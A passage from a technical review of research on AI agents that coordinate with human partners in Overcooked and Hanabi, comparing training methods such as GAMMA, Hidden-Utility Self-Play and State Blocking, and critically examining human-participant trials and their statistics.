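The first term is behaviour cloning with the style as an extra input. It trains the encoder to pass on whatever helps the decoder predict the player's actions. The second term is a penalty that grows as the encoder's distribution moves away from $\mathcal{N}(0,I)$, a standard bell curve around zero in each of the 16 numbers. If the encoder centres a game's style at distance $m$ from zero, with a standard deviation of 1 in each number, the penalty is $\beta m^2/2$. Without this penalty, the encoder could place each recorded game in its own region far from zero. The decoder would then reproduce those games well, but a style drawn at random would probably fall where the decoder had learned nothing.

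To create a new partner, the program samples $z$ from a standard normal distribution and keeps it fixed for the whole game, while the decoder chooses the partner's actions. The adaptive agent trains by reinforcement learning with a new partner in each game. If the model has learned a style that favors tomatoes, a partner with that style can choose tomatoes every time a pot is empty, so the agent benefits from remembering which soup the partner made last.

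Liang and colleagues also trained GAMMA on recordings of artificial agents, pairing up members of existing partner pools and recording 100,000 of their games. The hope is that styles between two recorded ones correspond to plausible new partners, but this will not always be true. For example, a partner halfway between a cook who circles clockwise and one who circles anticlockwise may be unable to settle on a direction.

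### Steering the samples towards people

A pool of simulated partners contains styles that no person has, and human recordings are scarce. Liang and colleagues therefore learn the styles from simulated games first and then use the human games to choose among them. They assume between 20 and 50 human recordings. The encoder turns each into a style, and the average of these is

$$\bar z=\mathbb{E}_{\tau_h\sim D_h}\big[\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q(z\mid\tau_h)}[z]\big],$$

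where $D_h$ is the set of human recordings. New partners then come from $\mathcal{N}(\bar z,I)$, the same bell curve moved to the centre of the human styles. The researchers also train the decoder a little further on the human games. Retraining the encoder as well worked poorly at first, which they put down to overfitting on so few games, but a larger penalty $\beta$ largely fixed it.

Steering by an average can underrepresent less common styles of play, a weakness that Liang and colleagues do not discuss. Suppose that one of the 16 numbers is about −2 for people who walk clockwise and +2 for those who walk anticlockwise. If people are evenly split, the average is 0 and steering has no effect on that number. If nine in ten walk clockwise, the average is −1.6. Only about one simulated partner in 18 then falls on the anticlockwise side of zero, compared with one person in ten who walks that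 way, and few of those partners come close to +2. Tomato cooks would be underrepresented in the same way in a population of mostly onion cooks. Drawing styles near individual human recordings, rather than near their average, would preserve these minority styles.

### How GAMMA did with simulated partners

Liang and colleagues applied GAMMA to three pools of partners. Two came from Fictitious Co-Play and Maximum Entropy Population training, and the third came from CoMeDi, the method of *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, which looks for partners who score badly with one another. For each pool, they compared an agent trained with generated partners to one trained directly with the pool. They tested both agents with a human proxy cloned from recordings that had not been used in training.

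Across the five original kitchens and a new one, the agents trained with generated partners scored at least as well as the others. The difference was largest in Counter Circuit and in the new kitchen, Multi-strategy Counter, which adds tomatoes to Counter Circuit and lets a wrong ingredient ruin a soup. Both kitchens allow many ways to share the work.

GAMMA had no information that the pools lacked, so the gain must come from how it used the pools. Part of the gain may be due to the pools being small. The Fictitious Co-Play pool came from eight training runs, a quarter of the number Strouse and colleagues used. The decoder's imperfect imitation may also have led to more unusual states, which would help for the reason Gessler and colleagues gave.

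A generative model can interpolate between the habits in recorded play, but it cannot add a preference that is absent from every recording. In Multi-strategy Counter, the CoMeDi pool contained no partners who cooked tomatoes. Liang and colleagues explain that an onion cook and a tomato cook can irreversibly ruin the game for each other, and CoMeDi avoids putting such a pair in one pool. GAMMA learned from this pool's games and never produced a tomato cook either.

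Results were less clear for agents that learned from human recordings. In Counter Circuit, the steered version of GAMMA learned faster with the held-out proxy than an agent trained with an ordinary clone, but its final score was no higher. Liang and colleagues expected this, because an agent trained with one clone can exploit the quirks of another made in the same way. The steered version did better with self-play agents as partners, and did better with people than the proxy test had suggested.

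A map of play styles supports Yu and colleagues' criticism of proxies. When Liang and colleagues encoded human games and games played by a clone, the clone's styles covered only part of the area that human styles covered, and GAMMA's samples covered more of it. The map is weaker evidence than a score because it reduces the encoding from 16 numbers to two and relies on GAMMA's own encoder to measure which games are similar.

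### A larger collection of human games

The Overcooked proxies learned from only a few games per kitchen. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025) used 147,621 games of Hanabi from hanab.live, a website where people play the game. Players cannot see their own cards, so they rely on hints. Each hint uses one of eight shared tokens and identifies every card of one colour or number in the partner's hand. Players must play each colour in order from 1 to 5. Three wrong plays end the game, and in this challenge the team then scores zero.

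The recorded players all follow the H-group conventions, a written collection of techniques that players learn gradually and combine. For example, players agree on which card to discard when they have nothing better to do, so a hint about this card can be a warning to keep it.

Dizdarević and colleagues first cloned the players using a network with a memory of the game so far. The clones imitated the players well but were brittle. Playing with their own copies, the two-player clones lost all three lives in 11% and 18% of games, and the three-player clones did so in about 70%. One mistake could lead a clone to a position unlike any in the recordings, where it made more mistakes.

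The researchers then improved each clone through self-play, with a penalty for moving away from human play. Training minimised

$$(1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{RL}+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{BC}\,\|\,\pi_{HP}\big).$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{RL}$ is the reinforcement-learning loss, $\pi_{BC}$ is the original clone and $\pi_{HP}$ is the human proxy. The weight $\lambda$ was between 0.1 and 0.3. Zero scores almost disappeared, and the two-player proxies averaged about 22.8 of 25 points when playing with copies of themselves, close to the human average of 23.1.

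Dizdarević and colleagues checked in several ways whether the proxies still played like people. The proxies cooperated well with the original clones. The two-player proxies' most probable move matched the person's move 63% of the time, 3 and 8 percentage points less often than the clones' did. They also gave hints about as often as people and had about as much information about the cards they played. When the researchers set $\lambda$ to zero in a separate experiment, the resulting agent scored well with a copy of itself but badly with the clone, and it predicted only 33% of human moves, half as many as the clone.

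These checks compare the proxies with the typical player, so they do not show that two proxies cover the range of players. Averages for hints and knowledge could match even if every proxy had the same style. The proxies also play too well to represent most suboptimal partners. The recordings contain no zero scores, so games in which people lost all their lives seem to be missing, and the reinforcement learning removed many of the errors that cloning had left. Dizdarević and colleagues have not yet tested the proxies with people.

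### Scores in the Hanabi challenge

Entrants can train their agents on 3,079 released games, but they never receive the proxies, which run on the organisers' server, so an agent cannot practise with the proxies that will test it. The table gives the average scores of the first entries, all from the organisers.

| Agent | Two players | Three players |
|---|---|---|
| Off-Belief Learning | 21.04 | – |
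| Human-aware: trained with a clone of the released games | 19.41 | 11.89 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 14.01 | 11.55 |
| Other-Play | 13.91 | 12.87 |
| Clone of the released games, improved as the proxies were | 12.76 | 14.03 |
| Self-play | 10.16 | 6.34 |
| DeepSeek-R1 with the conventions | 9.91 | 14.62 |
| DeepSeek-R1 without them | 5.43 | 14.38 |
| Clone of the released games | 2.12 | 3.31 |
| *For comparison: human-aware, with a clone of the full dataset* | 22.59 | 18.80 |
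| *For comparison: the human proxies themselves* | 22.76 | 20.86 |

The best two-player entry used no human data. It used Off-Belief Learning, which trains an agent in levels. At the first level, the agent interprets its partner's past moves as if they were random, so it takes hints only at their literal meaning and cannot build private codes. At each later level, it interprets the moves as if an agent from the level below had made them. The entry used the fourth level.

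Recordings can still be useful. An agent trained with a clone of the full dataset, which had a hundred times as many games as the organisers used to train their own entries, came within 0.2 points of the proxies in the two-player game. Its test was easy, because its training partner and test partners had learned from the same games. Still, the comparison suggests that a shortage of data limited the human-aware entry more than its method did.

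Predicting people accurately also did not make an agent a good partner. The plain clone had the lowest prediction error of all the entries but also the lowest two-player score. The human-aware agent was among the worst at predicting human moves but scored 17 points more than the clone, so a good partner does not have to act as a person would in its place.

DeepSeek-R1, a language model, had no special training for Hanabi. A written description of the H-group conventions raised its average two-player score from 5.43 to 9.91. Its median score was still zero, because it lost all three lives in at least half of its games. It averaged about 20 in the rest. The conventions made hardly any difference with three players. The organisers ran only 100 games with the model, compared with 1,000 for the other agents, so a small difference could be due to chance.

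None of the challenge's entries used hidden preferences in training, so its results don't show whether assuming biases would help with these partners. Yu and colleagues' lists of kitchen events also have no obvious equivalent in a game that depends on what hints mean.

### Language models in 2026, and what people read into a hint

Later tests of language models in Hanabi have mostly paired them with one another. In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models in teams of two to five, and the best averaged about 15 points. DeepSeek-R1 scored 14.2 in a two-player team with a copy of itself. This is not directly comparable to its 5.43 with the human proxies, because Ramesh and colleagues let a team keep its points after a third mistake ends the game, while the challenge gives it zero.

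When different models played together, they scored between what the weaker and the stronger model each scored with copies of itself. Agents trained by self-play usually do much worse than that with strangers. Language models may have an advantage when playing with other language models, because they have read similar texts. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* also includes Hanabi among its games, with models as partners.

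People expect a hint to convey more than its literal content. Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026), in *The Convention Gap*, measured how much this matters. Before each play, they calculated the chance that the card would fail, given only the literal content of the hints and the cards in view. In one example, the hints leave eight equally likely possibilities, three of which are playable, so the chance of failure is 5/8. The convention gap is the average of these chances minus the share of plays that failed. They prove that the gap is zero over many games if the shuffle is fair, there is no outside information, and the partner's choices reveal nothing beyond their literal content.

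In games between people on hanab.live, the gap was 26.2 percentage points. In games between simple rule-based programs, it was −0.6, mostly because the programs played cards known to be safe. Off-Belief Learning agents had a gap of 1.6 points at the first level and 21.7 at the fifth. Agents at the higher levels infer more from a hint, as people do, which may be why the fourth level did so well with the Hanabi proxies.

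In older recordings of people playing with three AI partners, two of the AIs chose hints by reasoning about which actions the hints should prompt, while the third, called Outer, did not. People took similar risks with all three, playing cards whose literal chance of failure averaged 38% to 41%. Only 14.4% of their plays failed with the most helpful partner, compared with 34.4% with Outer. People seem to have kept reading intentions into Outer's hints when there was much less intention to find, a habit that could count as a bias. A designer listing possible preferences might well have missed it.

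### Recorded play or assumed bias

Unlike an assumed pool, recordings reveal habits that nobody thought to list and give some idea of how common each one is. But they describe only the people who were recorded. Fukushima and colleagues warn that hanab.live players are not typical of casual players, because their community publishes its conventions. In the recordings with AI partners, two of the 228 participants made 53% of the human plays.

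A small dataset can also miss uncommon habits. Carroll and colleagues kept 15 games in Counter Circuit. Even if 30 different people played them, a habit shared by one person in 20 would be absent from the data about 21% of the time. Dropping the lowest-scoring games made habits that lower scores even rarer. People who were recorded playing with other people may also behave differently with an agent that keeps getting in their way.

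The choice of task matters most for the woman in Distant Tomato, because games in kitchens with only onions would never reveal her preference for tomatoes, however many were recorded. Hidden-Utility Self-Play can add a simulated partner that prefers tomatoes to the training pool before anyone has recorded a person who plays that way.

Yu and colleagues suggest combining the two sources by using recordings to set how often each assumed preference appears. GAMMA's steering already works this way, but Liang and colleagues applied it only to pools whose members play for the task's score. Nobody in these studies trained GAMMA on a pool with hidden preferences and then steered it with games from a kitchen where people had a real choice of which soup to make.

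## Trials with human participants

People in a trial may have habits that are missing from any script or recording, and they can say afterwards whether the agent helped. But how they play also depends on what the researchers ask of them. For example, a player who prefers cooking with tomatoes may give them up if she earns money for every soup.

### Payment for every soup

Strouse and colleagues tested Fictitious Co-Play with 114 people, whom they recruited online. Each person played 20 one-minute games, four in each of the five original kitchens, with a different agent each time. There were five kinds of agent:

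- Fictitious Co-Play with the full partner pool;
- Fictitious Co-Play with only the fully trained copies;
- a human-aware agent, trained with a clone of recorded players;
- self-play;
- population play, in which 32 agents learn by playing with one another.

After every two games, participants said which of the two partners they preferred and how strongly. They earned 10 cents per soup on top of a fixed payment. The average bonus was $6.74, so a typical pair delivered between three and four soups per game.

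Fictitious Co-Play with the full pool delivered the most soups. The published test statistics give a rough idea of the size of its lead. Each agent played about 456 games, so a statistic of $t$ corresponds to a difference of about $t\sqrt{2/456}$ standard deviations.

| Full Fictitious Co-Play compared with | $t$ for soups delivered | Approximate lead, in standard deviations | $p$ for participants' preference |
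|---|---|---|---|
| Human-aware agent | 7.8 | 0.5 | .047 |
| Population play | 8.2 | 0.5 | .011 |
| Self-play | 12.3 | 0.8 | < .001 |
| Fictitious Co-Play, fully trained copies only | 14.4 | 1.0 | .003 |

The largest gap was with the agent that had trained only with 32 unfamiliar experts. That training did little to prepare it for people, and most of the improvement came from adding the unskilled copies. This result agrees with the tests with artificial partners and is good evidence that an agent meant to work with people should train with weak players.

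Strouse and colleagues also found that participants stood still most of the time and used both pots about equally. On a scale from 0 (equal use) to 1 (only one pot), people averaged 0.14 and the full Fictitious Co-Play agent 0.11, while the other agents strongly favoured one pot.

The trial provides weaker evidence about the value of human data. The human-aware agent trained with a partner cloned from half the recordings of only five games per kitchen, so a better clone might have narrowed the gap. Tomatoes were the only ingredient, so the trial also can't show a preference between soups.

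### Free play, then play for points

Yu and colleagues designed their trial to reveal preferences. They assigned 12 of their 60 volunteers to each of five kitchens, including the two that stock both onions and tomatoes. Each volunteer played with four agents, each trained with a different method: Hidden-Utility Self-Play, Fictitious Co-Play, Maximum Entropy Population training and Trajectory Diversity.

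In the first stage, volunteers played freely, with no time limit, and then ranked the agents by helpfulness. In the second, they tried to score as many points as possible in 24 games, three with each agent from each of the two starting positions. This gave 72 scored games per agent in each kitchen. The table averages results over the two positions, and its last column gives the range of the published standard deviations.

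| Kitchen | Hidden-Utility Self-Play | Fictitious Co-Play | Maximum Entropy Population | Trajectory Diversity | Standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 327.4 | 330.3 | 327.0 | 323.9 | 35–49 |
| Coordination Ring | 187.2 | 182.9 | 188.5 | 180.8 | 20–39 |
| Counter Circuit | 156.6 | 123.0 | 135.7 | 108.8 | 23–31 |
| Distant Tomato | 318.8 | 335.9 | 327.9 | 321.6 | 59–82 |
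| Many Orders | 382.5 | 316.8 | 320.6 | 323.5 | 48–63 |

(In Asymmetric Advantages, Hidden-Utility Self-Play and Trajectory Diversity have exactly the same average and standard deviation from the second position, so one entry may be a copying mistake.)

Hidden-Utility Self-Play led by about three soups in Many Orders and one in Counter Circuit. The same 12 people played all 72 games, so the games were not independent, but these leads are still unlikely to be chance. If the games had been independent, the leads would be more than six and four standard errors, respectively. In Asymmetric Advantages and Coordination Ring, the four methods scored about the same. Yu and colleagues think all four had reached the highest possible score there, but they give no reference score for agents slowed to human speed.

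The large gain in Many Orders came from the middle pot. The Hidden-Utility Self-Play agent took 5.6 soups per game from it, compared with 1.3 to 2.0 for the other agents, and these extra soups account for its whole lead. Participants complained that the other agents ignored this pot even when the person was trying to use it. But using a third pot raises the score with almost any partner, biased or not. The agent may have learned to use the middle pot simply because odd training partners left ingredients in it, while competent partners neglect it.

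In Counter Circuit, the agent was better at passing onions across the middle counter, which is again a skill that helps with any partner. But it did not have this advantage with human proxies, which supports Yu and colleagues' view that the proxies were too uniform to reveal it.

### What happened in Distant Tomato

In the kitchen that motivated the method, Hidden-Utility Self-Play had the lowest average score with human participants. It scored 17 points less than Fictitious Co-Play, a gap that is smaller than the value of one soup and could be due to chance. When its partner was the script that only places tomatoes, it had scored twelve times as much as the other agents.

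Yu and colleagues counted how often the agents added a tomato or an onion to a pot partly full of tomatoes. The Hidden-Utility Self-Play agent correctly added a tomato 1.41 times per game, and the others never did. It spoiled the soup by adding an onion 0.21 times per game, compared with 0.37 to 0.41 for the others.

These counts also show that the problem was rare. A wrong onion spoils at most one soup, so the older agents lost no more than about 0.4 soups per game this way, out of roughly 16 delivered. Avoiding half of those mistakes saves about four points, plus the time it takes to clear the pot. Most of the scored games cannot have been much like games with the tomato script.

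Yu and colleagues found that volunteers differed in their preferences for onions and tomatoes. They report a separate average score for games in which the person preferred onions, but not the number of people who preferred tomatoes or the scores of those people's games. Readers can partly reconstruct these missing figures by comparing the onion average with the average for all games.

| Agent | Person preferred onions | All games | Difference |
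|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden-Utility Self-Play | 340.3 | 318.8 | −22 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 343.7 | 335.9 | −8 |
| Maximum Entropy Population | 325.1 | 327.9 | +3 |
| Trajectory Diversity | 334.7 | 321.6 | −13 |

With onion cooks, Hidden-Utility Self-Play lost only 3 points to Fictitious Co-Play, so learning to handle odd partners cost it little with ordinary ones. The remaining games must have pulled its average down. If a share $s$ of an agent's games were with onion cooks, and $O$ and $A$ are its averages for those games and for all games, the rest averaged

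$$\frac{A-sO}{1-s}.$$

If $s$ was three quarters for every agent, the other games averaged 254 points with Hidden-Utility Self-Play, 282 with Trajectory Diversity, 313 with Fictitious Co-Play and 336 with Maximum Entropy Population training. The Hidden-Utility Self-Play agent would then have scored lowest of the four with biased partners, even though it was trained for them.

Yet participants commonly agreed that it was the best partner in this kitchen. These findings are compatible if the share of tomato games depended on the agent, and there is good reason to expect that it did.

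### How instructions can hide a preference

Yu and colleagues note that a person who is trying to score points may adapt to the agent's strategy. The earlier soup-choosing example shows how this affects a trial. In that example, an onion soup earns 20 points, a tomato soup earns 12 and a mixed soup earns nothing. Suppose the person also gets private enjoyment worth $\kappa$ points from each finished tomato soup.

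If an agent always brings onions, a player can never finish a tomato soup, so she makes onion soup, which is worth 20 points to her, however much she likes tomatoes. With an agent that follows her lead, tomato soup is worth $12+\kappa$ to her, where $\kappa$ is the extra value she places on it, and she chooses it whenever $\kappa$ exceeds 8. If $\kappa$ is 10, the agent that follows her lead leaves her 2 points better off by her own measure but lowers the recorded score by 8.

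If a trial recorded only the score, the helpful agent would therefore rank below the stubborn one. There would also be fewer tomato cooks in the stubborn agent's games, although the same people played with both agents. This may have happened in Distant Tomato, but it can't be confirmed from the published averages.

Instructions and payments change how much a person cares about the score. If each point is worth $w$ to her, she cooks tomatoes with the helpful agent only when $\kappa>8w$. With $\kappa=10$, she does so at $w=1$ but not at $w=2$. A bonus for every soup, or a request to score as highly as possible, can therefore hide a preference that would show in ordinary play.

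A direct test needs to measure scores while people have no reason to suppress their preferences, and neither stage of Yu and colleagues' trial did both. In free play, people could follow their preferences, but the researchers collected only rankings and comments. In the second stage, they collected scores, but only after telling people to maximise them. The volunteers were still unfamiliar to the agents, but by then they had explored all four agents and could use what they had learned. For example, someone who had watched an agent spoil her tomato soup knew not to start another.

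In free play, people have no goal and may do strange things to see how the agent reacts, as some participants in Carroll and colleagues' 2019 trial seem to have done. A volunteer who fills a pot with tomatoes may therefore be testing the agent rather than showing a preference for tomatoes.

Researchers could avoid both problems by giving participants a known preference. For example, they could secretly promise some people, but not others, a larger bonus for tomato soups than for onion soups. They would then know each person's hidden reward function and could assign it at random. They could also compare agents by both the person's private earnings and the task's score. Alternatively, they could first watch each person cook alone and note which soup she chooses.

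### Human recordings in the training data

Liang and colleagues tested nine agents with 80 people, also recruited online, on Counter Circuit and Multi-strategy Counter, its variant with tomatoes. Each game lasted one minute. Participants played with the agents in random order and rated every agent after playing with it. The table gives average scores with standard errors. "Generated" partners come from GAMMA, the model that learns styles of play from recorded games.

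| Training partners | Counter Circuit | Multi-strategy Counter |
|---|---|---|
| Fictitious Co-Play pool | 26.2 ± 1.0 | 34.4 ± 1.5 |
| Generated from that pool | 57.9 ± 1.4 | 65.4 ± 1.2 |
| CoMeDi pool | 56.9 ± 1.4 | 27.1 ± 1.5 |
| Generated from that pool | 72.2 ± 1.6 | 34.7 ± 1.7 |
| Maximum Entropy Population pool | 76.2 ± 1.9 | 64.0 ± 2.1 |
| Generated from that pool | 81.1 ± 2.0 | 88.3 ± 2.5 |
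| Clone of human games | 53.5 ± 1.4 | 85.3 ± 2.3 |
| Generated from human games | 59.7 ± 1.4 | 77.5 ± 2.0 |
| Generated from the Maximum Entropy pool, steered towards human games | 91.1 ± 3.0 | 93.1 ± 3.2 |

Human data helped more than Strouse and colleagues' trial had suggested, but only in Multi-strategy Counter, the kitchen with two ingredients. There, an agent trained with a plain clone of human players scored 85 points, while the best agent trained directly with a pool of simulated partners scored 64. In Counter Circuit, the clone-trained agent scored 54 and the best pool-trained agent scored 76. Simulated partners may miss more of what people do when the kitchen has two ingredients.

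The later trial's setup also favoured human data more than the earlier one's. Liang and colleagues had a smaller Fictitious Co-Play pool and, in Counter Circuit, three times as many recorded human games.

Steering generated partners towards human games gave the highest score in both kitchens. Liang and colleagues report leads of 60% and 43% over the most competitive earlier methods, but their own table shows leads of 20% over the Maximum Entropy agent in Counter Circuit and 9% over the clone-trained agent in Multi-strategy Counter. The 9% lead is not statistically significant ($p=.43$ after correction for multiple comparisons).

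Agents scored higher in all six comparisons when they trained with partners generated from a simulated pool instead of with the pool itself. The increase was significant in every comparison except the one with the Maximum Entropy pool in Counter Circuit. Generating partners from human games alone helped in one kitchen and seemed to hurt in the other.

The standard errors may be too small. If each soup earned the usual 20 points, an average of 26.2 with a standard error of 1.0 requires more than 90 games. Only 80 people took part, so some must have played with the same kind of agent more than once. Treating those games as independent would make every comparison look more certain than it is.

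The two CoMeDi agents, which had never learned to use tomatoes, both scored lower in the version of Counter Circuit with tomatoes. The original agent fell from 57 to 27 and its generated counterpart from 72 to 35, while six of the other seven agents scored higher with tomatoes. This suggests indirectly that people in that kitchen do cook with tomatoes and that ignoring tomatoes greatly lowers an agent's score. It doesn't show that those people were biased, since tomato soup may sometimes have been the sensible choice.

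Participants' scores also rose as they played more games, and about half described themselves as new to Overcooked. The random order spreads this improvement evenly over the agents on average. However, each agent's average score still combines games by beginners with games by people who had learned what to expect, whereas most training pools contain partners that never learn.

### Avoiding partners, and trials that disagree

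*Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* reports a trial in which 40 people each played a one-minute game with each of seven agents in each of the five original kitchens, for a total of 1,400 games. The researchers hid which method had produced each agent and balanced the order across participants.

State Blocking, which trains an agent with partners that avoid certain states, had the highest score in every kitchen ($p<.001$). The researchers divided each score by the score that self-play agents earn with their own partners in that kitchen, so that easy kitchens do not dominate the comparison. State Blocking also had the fewest collisions per delivered soup and the highest ratings from participants, who rated their coordination with the agent from 1 to 7 after each game.

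For six of the seven methods, the researchers also counted events in an average game.

| Event per game | Self-play | Fictitious Co-Play | Maximum Entropy Population | E3T | GAMMA | State Blocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soup delivered | 1.2 | 1.4 | 2.1 | 2.6 | 1.4 | 2.9 |
| Item passed | 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Item received | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.9 | 0.7 | 1.2 | 2.2 |

State Blocking beat E3T, the self-play method with a partly random partner, by 0.3 soups per game, much less than its lead over GAMMA. Fictitious Co-Play and GAMMA passed items about as often as State Blocking, although the researchers describe passing as rare among the older methods. The methods differed more clearly in receiving items from a partner. In one recorded game, a person puts an ingredient on the counter of Counter Circuit. The State Blocking agent picks it up and finishes the soup, while the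 self-play agent collides with the person and carries on alone.

The results for the older methods differ a lot between trials. In Liang and colleagues' trial, training with partners generated by GAMMA led to more than twice the score of Fictitious Co-Play in Counter Circuit. In the State Blocking trial, the two methods led to the same average number of soups delivered. Fictitious Co-Play scored about 90% as much as Maximum Entropy Population training in Yu and colleagues' Counter Circuit games, but a third as much in Liang and colleagues'.

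The trials differ in the number of training runs behind each pool, the speed of the agents and the experience of the participants. Researchers who propose a new method also train the older ones and may tune them less carefully. In the trials of Fictitious Co-Play, GAMMA and State Blocking, the new method had the highest average score, and in Yu and colleagues' trial, participants preferred the new method overall. No independent group has repeated any of these comparisons with the original agents, so the ranking of the methods is less certain than the small $p$-values suggest.

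### An agent that updates its guess during the game

*Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) presents TALENTS, an agent for partners who change strategy partway through a game. Like GAMMA, it learns styles of play from recorded games between artificial agents. A clustering algorithm then sorts the styles into a few types. During training, the agent receives its partner's type and learns a separate adjustment to its action choices for each type.

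When the agent meets a person, nobody can tell it her type. The learned model therefore predicts her next move once for each type, and the agent compares the predictions with what she does. It keeps a weight $w_i$ for each of $N$ types and updates it by a rule called fixed share, which in its standard form is

$$w_i\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,\frac{w_i\,e^{-\eta\ell_i}}{\sum_j w_j\,e^{-\eta\ell_j}}+\frac{\alpha}{N}.$$

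Here $\ell_i$ is the error of type $i$'s prediction, and $\eta$ sets how strongly errors count. The fraction shifts weight towards the types that predict well. The last term gives every type a small share of the weight after each move, so no type drops out.

An invented example shows why the small share matters. Suppose there are two types, onion cook and tomato cook, and each move is three times as likely under the correct type as under the other. A person cooks onions for 20 moves and then switches to tomatoes. Without sharing, the odds in favor of the onion type have tripled 20 times, so the agent needs 21 tomato moves before it favors the tomato type. With $\alpha=0.05$, the weight of the tomato type never falls below 2.5%, and three tomato moves are enough. However, a few accidental moves can then also mislead the agent.

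The researchers tested TALENTS in a harder version of Overcooked with three cooking stations, two recipes, time limits on orders and bonuses for quick delivery. They report that it outperformed existing methods with artificial partners and with people in an online study. This suggests that inferring a partner's strategy during play helps, at least in a kitchen where people have several good strategies.

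The agent can still recognize only types that resemble those in the recorded games. If none of the recorded agents cooked tomatoes for their own sake, the agent would assign a person who did to the closest type, even if that type predicted her poorly. Each training partner also keeps one type for a whole game, so the agent gets no practice with partners who switch types mid-game. Combining this kind of inference with learning can also be difficult. When Liang and colleagues gave their agent its partner's style as an extra input, the agent learned faster at first, but its performance declined with further training.

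### Which trials looked for a bias

Most of these trials measured how well agents work with people in general. The researchers assumed that participants would differ in useful ways and did not check what each one wanted.

| Trial | People | Choice of soup | Encouragement to score | Observations of participants' own habits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strouse and colleagues | 114 | None | Payment per soup | Movement and use of the two pots |
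| Yu and colleagues | 60 | In two of five kitchens | None in free play, then an instruction | Preference for onions or tomatoes in Distant Tomato |
| Liang and colleagues | 80 | In one of two kitchens | Not specified | Gaming experience and improvement with practice |
| *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* | 40 | None | Not specified | Collisions with the agent |

Only Yu and colleagues both let people express a preference and recorded it, but they tested only 12 people in the Distant Tomato layout and did not publish the scores of those who preferred tomatoes. The other trials can show that training with varied or unskilled partners helps agents cooperate with people, but not how much of the benefit comes from preparing agents for people who want something other than points.

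Among the other trials, Strouse and colleagues came closest to observing a bias when they measured movement and pot use. A habit of standing still lowers the score and is consistent across people, so an agent can prepare for it. But the habit probably reflects slow reactions and inexperience more than a wish to stand still, and half-trained or slowed partners represent it better than partners with a hidden preference.

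### When ratings and scores disagree

People can make up for a poor partner by doing more of the work themselves. Liang and colleagues point out that this narrows the score gap between agents without making the poor one any less frustrating, so they also asked participants for ratings.

In several comparisons, participants' ratings of the agents did not follow the scores. Strouse and colleagues' participants delivered about as many soups with the human-aware agent as with population play, but preferred the human-aware agent ($p=.003$). In Multi-strategy Counter, the agent trained with partners generated from human games scored 8 points less than the clone-trained agent, but Liang and colleagues' participants rated it higher. In Counter Circuit, the CoMeDi agent received high ratings although it scored 57 and other agents scored 76 or more.

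The comments suggest what people value in a partner, and many concern movement. Participants in Strouse and colleagues' trial noticed that some partners went around them while others stayed stuck until the participant moved. One, who moved more slowly than the agents, preferred partners that let her hand them tomatoes and plates. A participant in Liang and colleagues' trial began putting onions on the counter to save time and was pleased when the agent did the same. Others praised agents for acting logically and disliked those that carried onions around for no apparent reason.

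An agent's predictability also matters when its human partner is biased, because a person can work around an agent's fixed habit once she knows it. An agent that keeps revising its guess about her may be harder to predict than one that always does the same task, such as cooking onions.

Ratings have limitations of their own. They may partly repeat the score, since people tend to think well of a partner with whom they have just succeeded, and more so if success earned them money. Yu and colleagues avoided some of this by collecting their rankings before the scored games, but those rankings come from few people. They measured the preference for agent A over agent B in a kitchen as

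$$\frac{N_A-N_B}{N},$$

where $N_A$ people ranked A higher, $N_B$ ranked B higher, and $N$ was 12. If one person changes her mind, the result moves by 17 percentage points.

Hidden-Utility Self-Play did best by this measure in every kitchen except Coordination Ring, where participants ranked the Maximum Entropy agent higher. Participants there complained mainly about partners who blocked the way, yet Yu and colleagues observed that only the Hidden-Utility Self-Play agent made room for the person. The reversed ranking could be chance, since there were only a dozen participants, or they may have cared about something the researchers did not notice.

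### A planned test of cross-play

Trials are slow and expensive, so researchers usually choose among agents by testing them with artificial partners first. Simmons and colleagues plan a Lunar Lander study with 100 people to find out whether cross-play rankings predict results with humans.

Evidence is mixed on whether tests with simulated partners predict results with people. Wang and colleagues' self-play test partners poorly predicted results with people in Counter Circuit, but State Blocking performed best both in cross-play and with people. A study in a different game would show whether the mismatch is specific to Overcooked. It would also test the effect of slow reactions, which the Overcooked trials hardly isolate.

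Small differences between agents will be hard to confirm. In cross-play, where agents were paired with unfamiliar partners, the agents trained with slowed partners scored within 5 points of two of their rivals. People's scores in the pilot had a standard deviation of 211 points. If the new scores vary as much, the average of 100 single games will have a standard error of about 21 points. The study could still detect a large failure with human partners, but ranking agents that are nearly equal in cross-play would require each person to fly many games with every agent.
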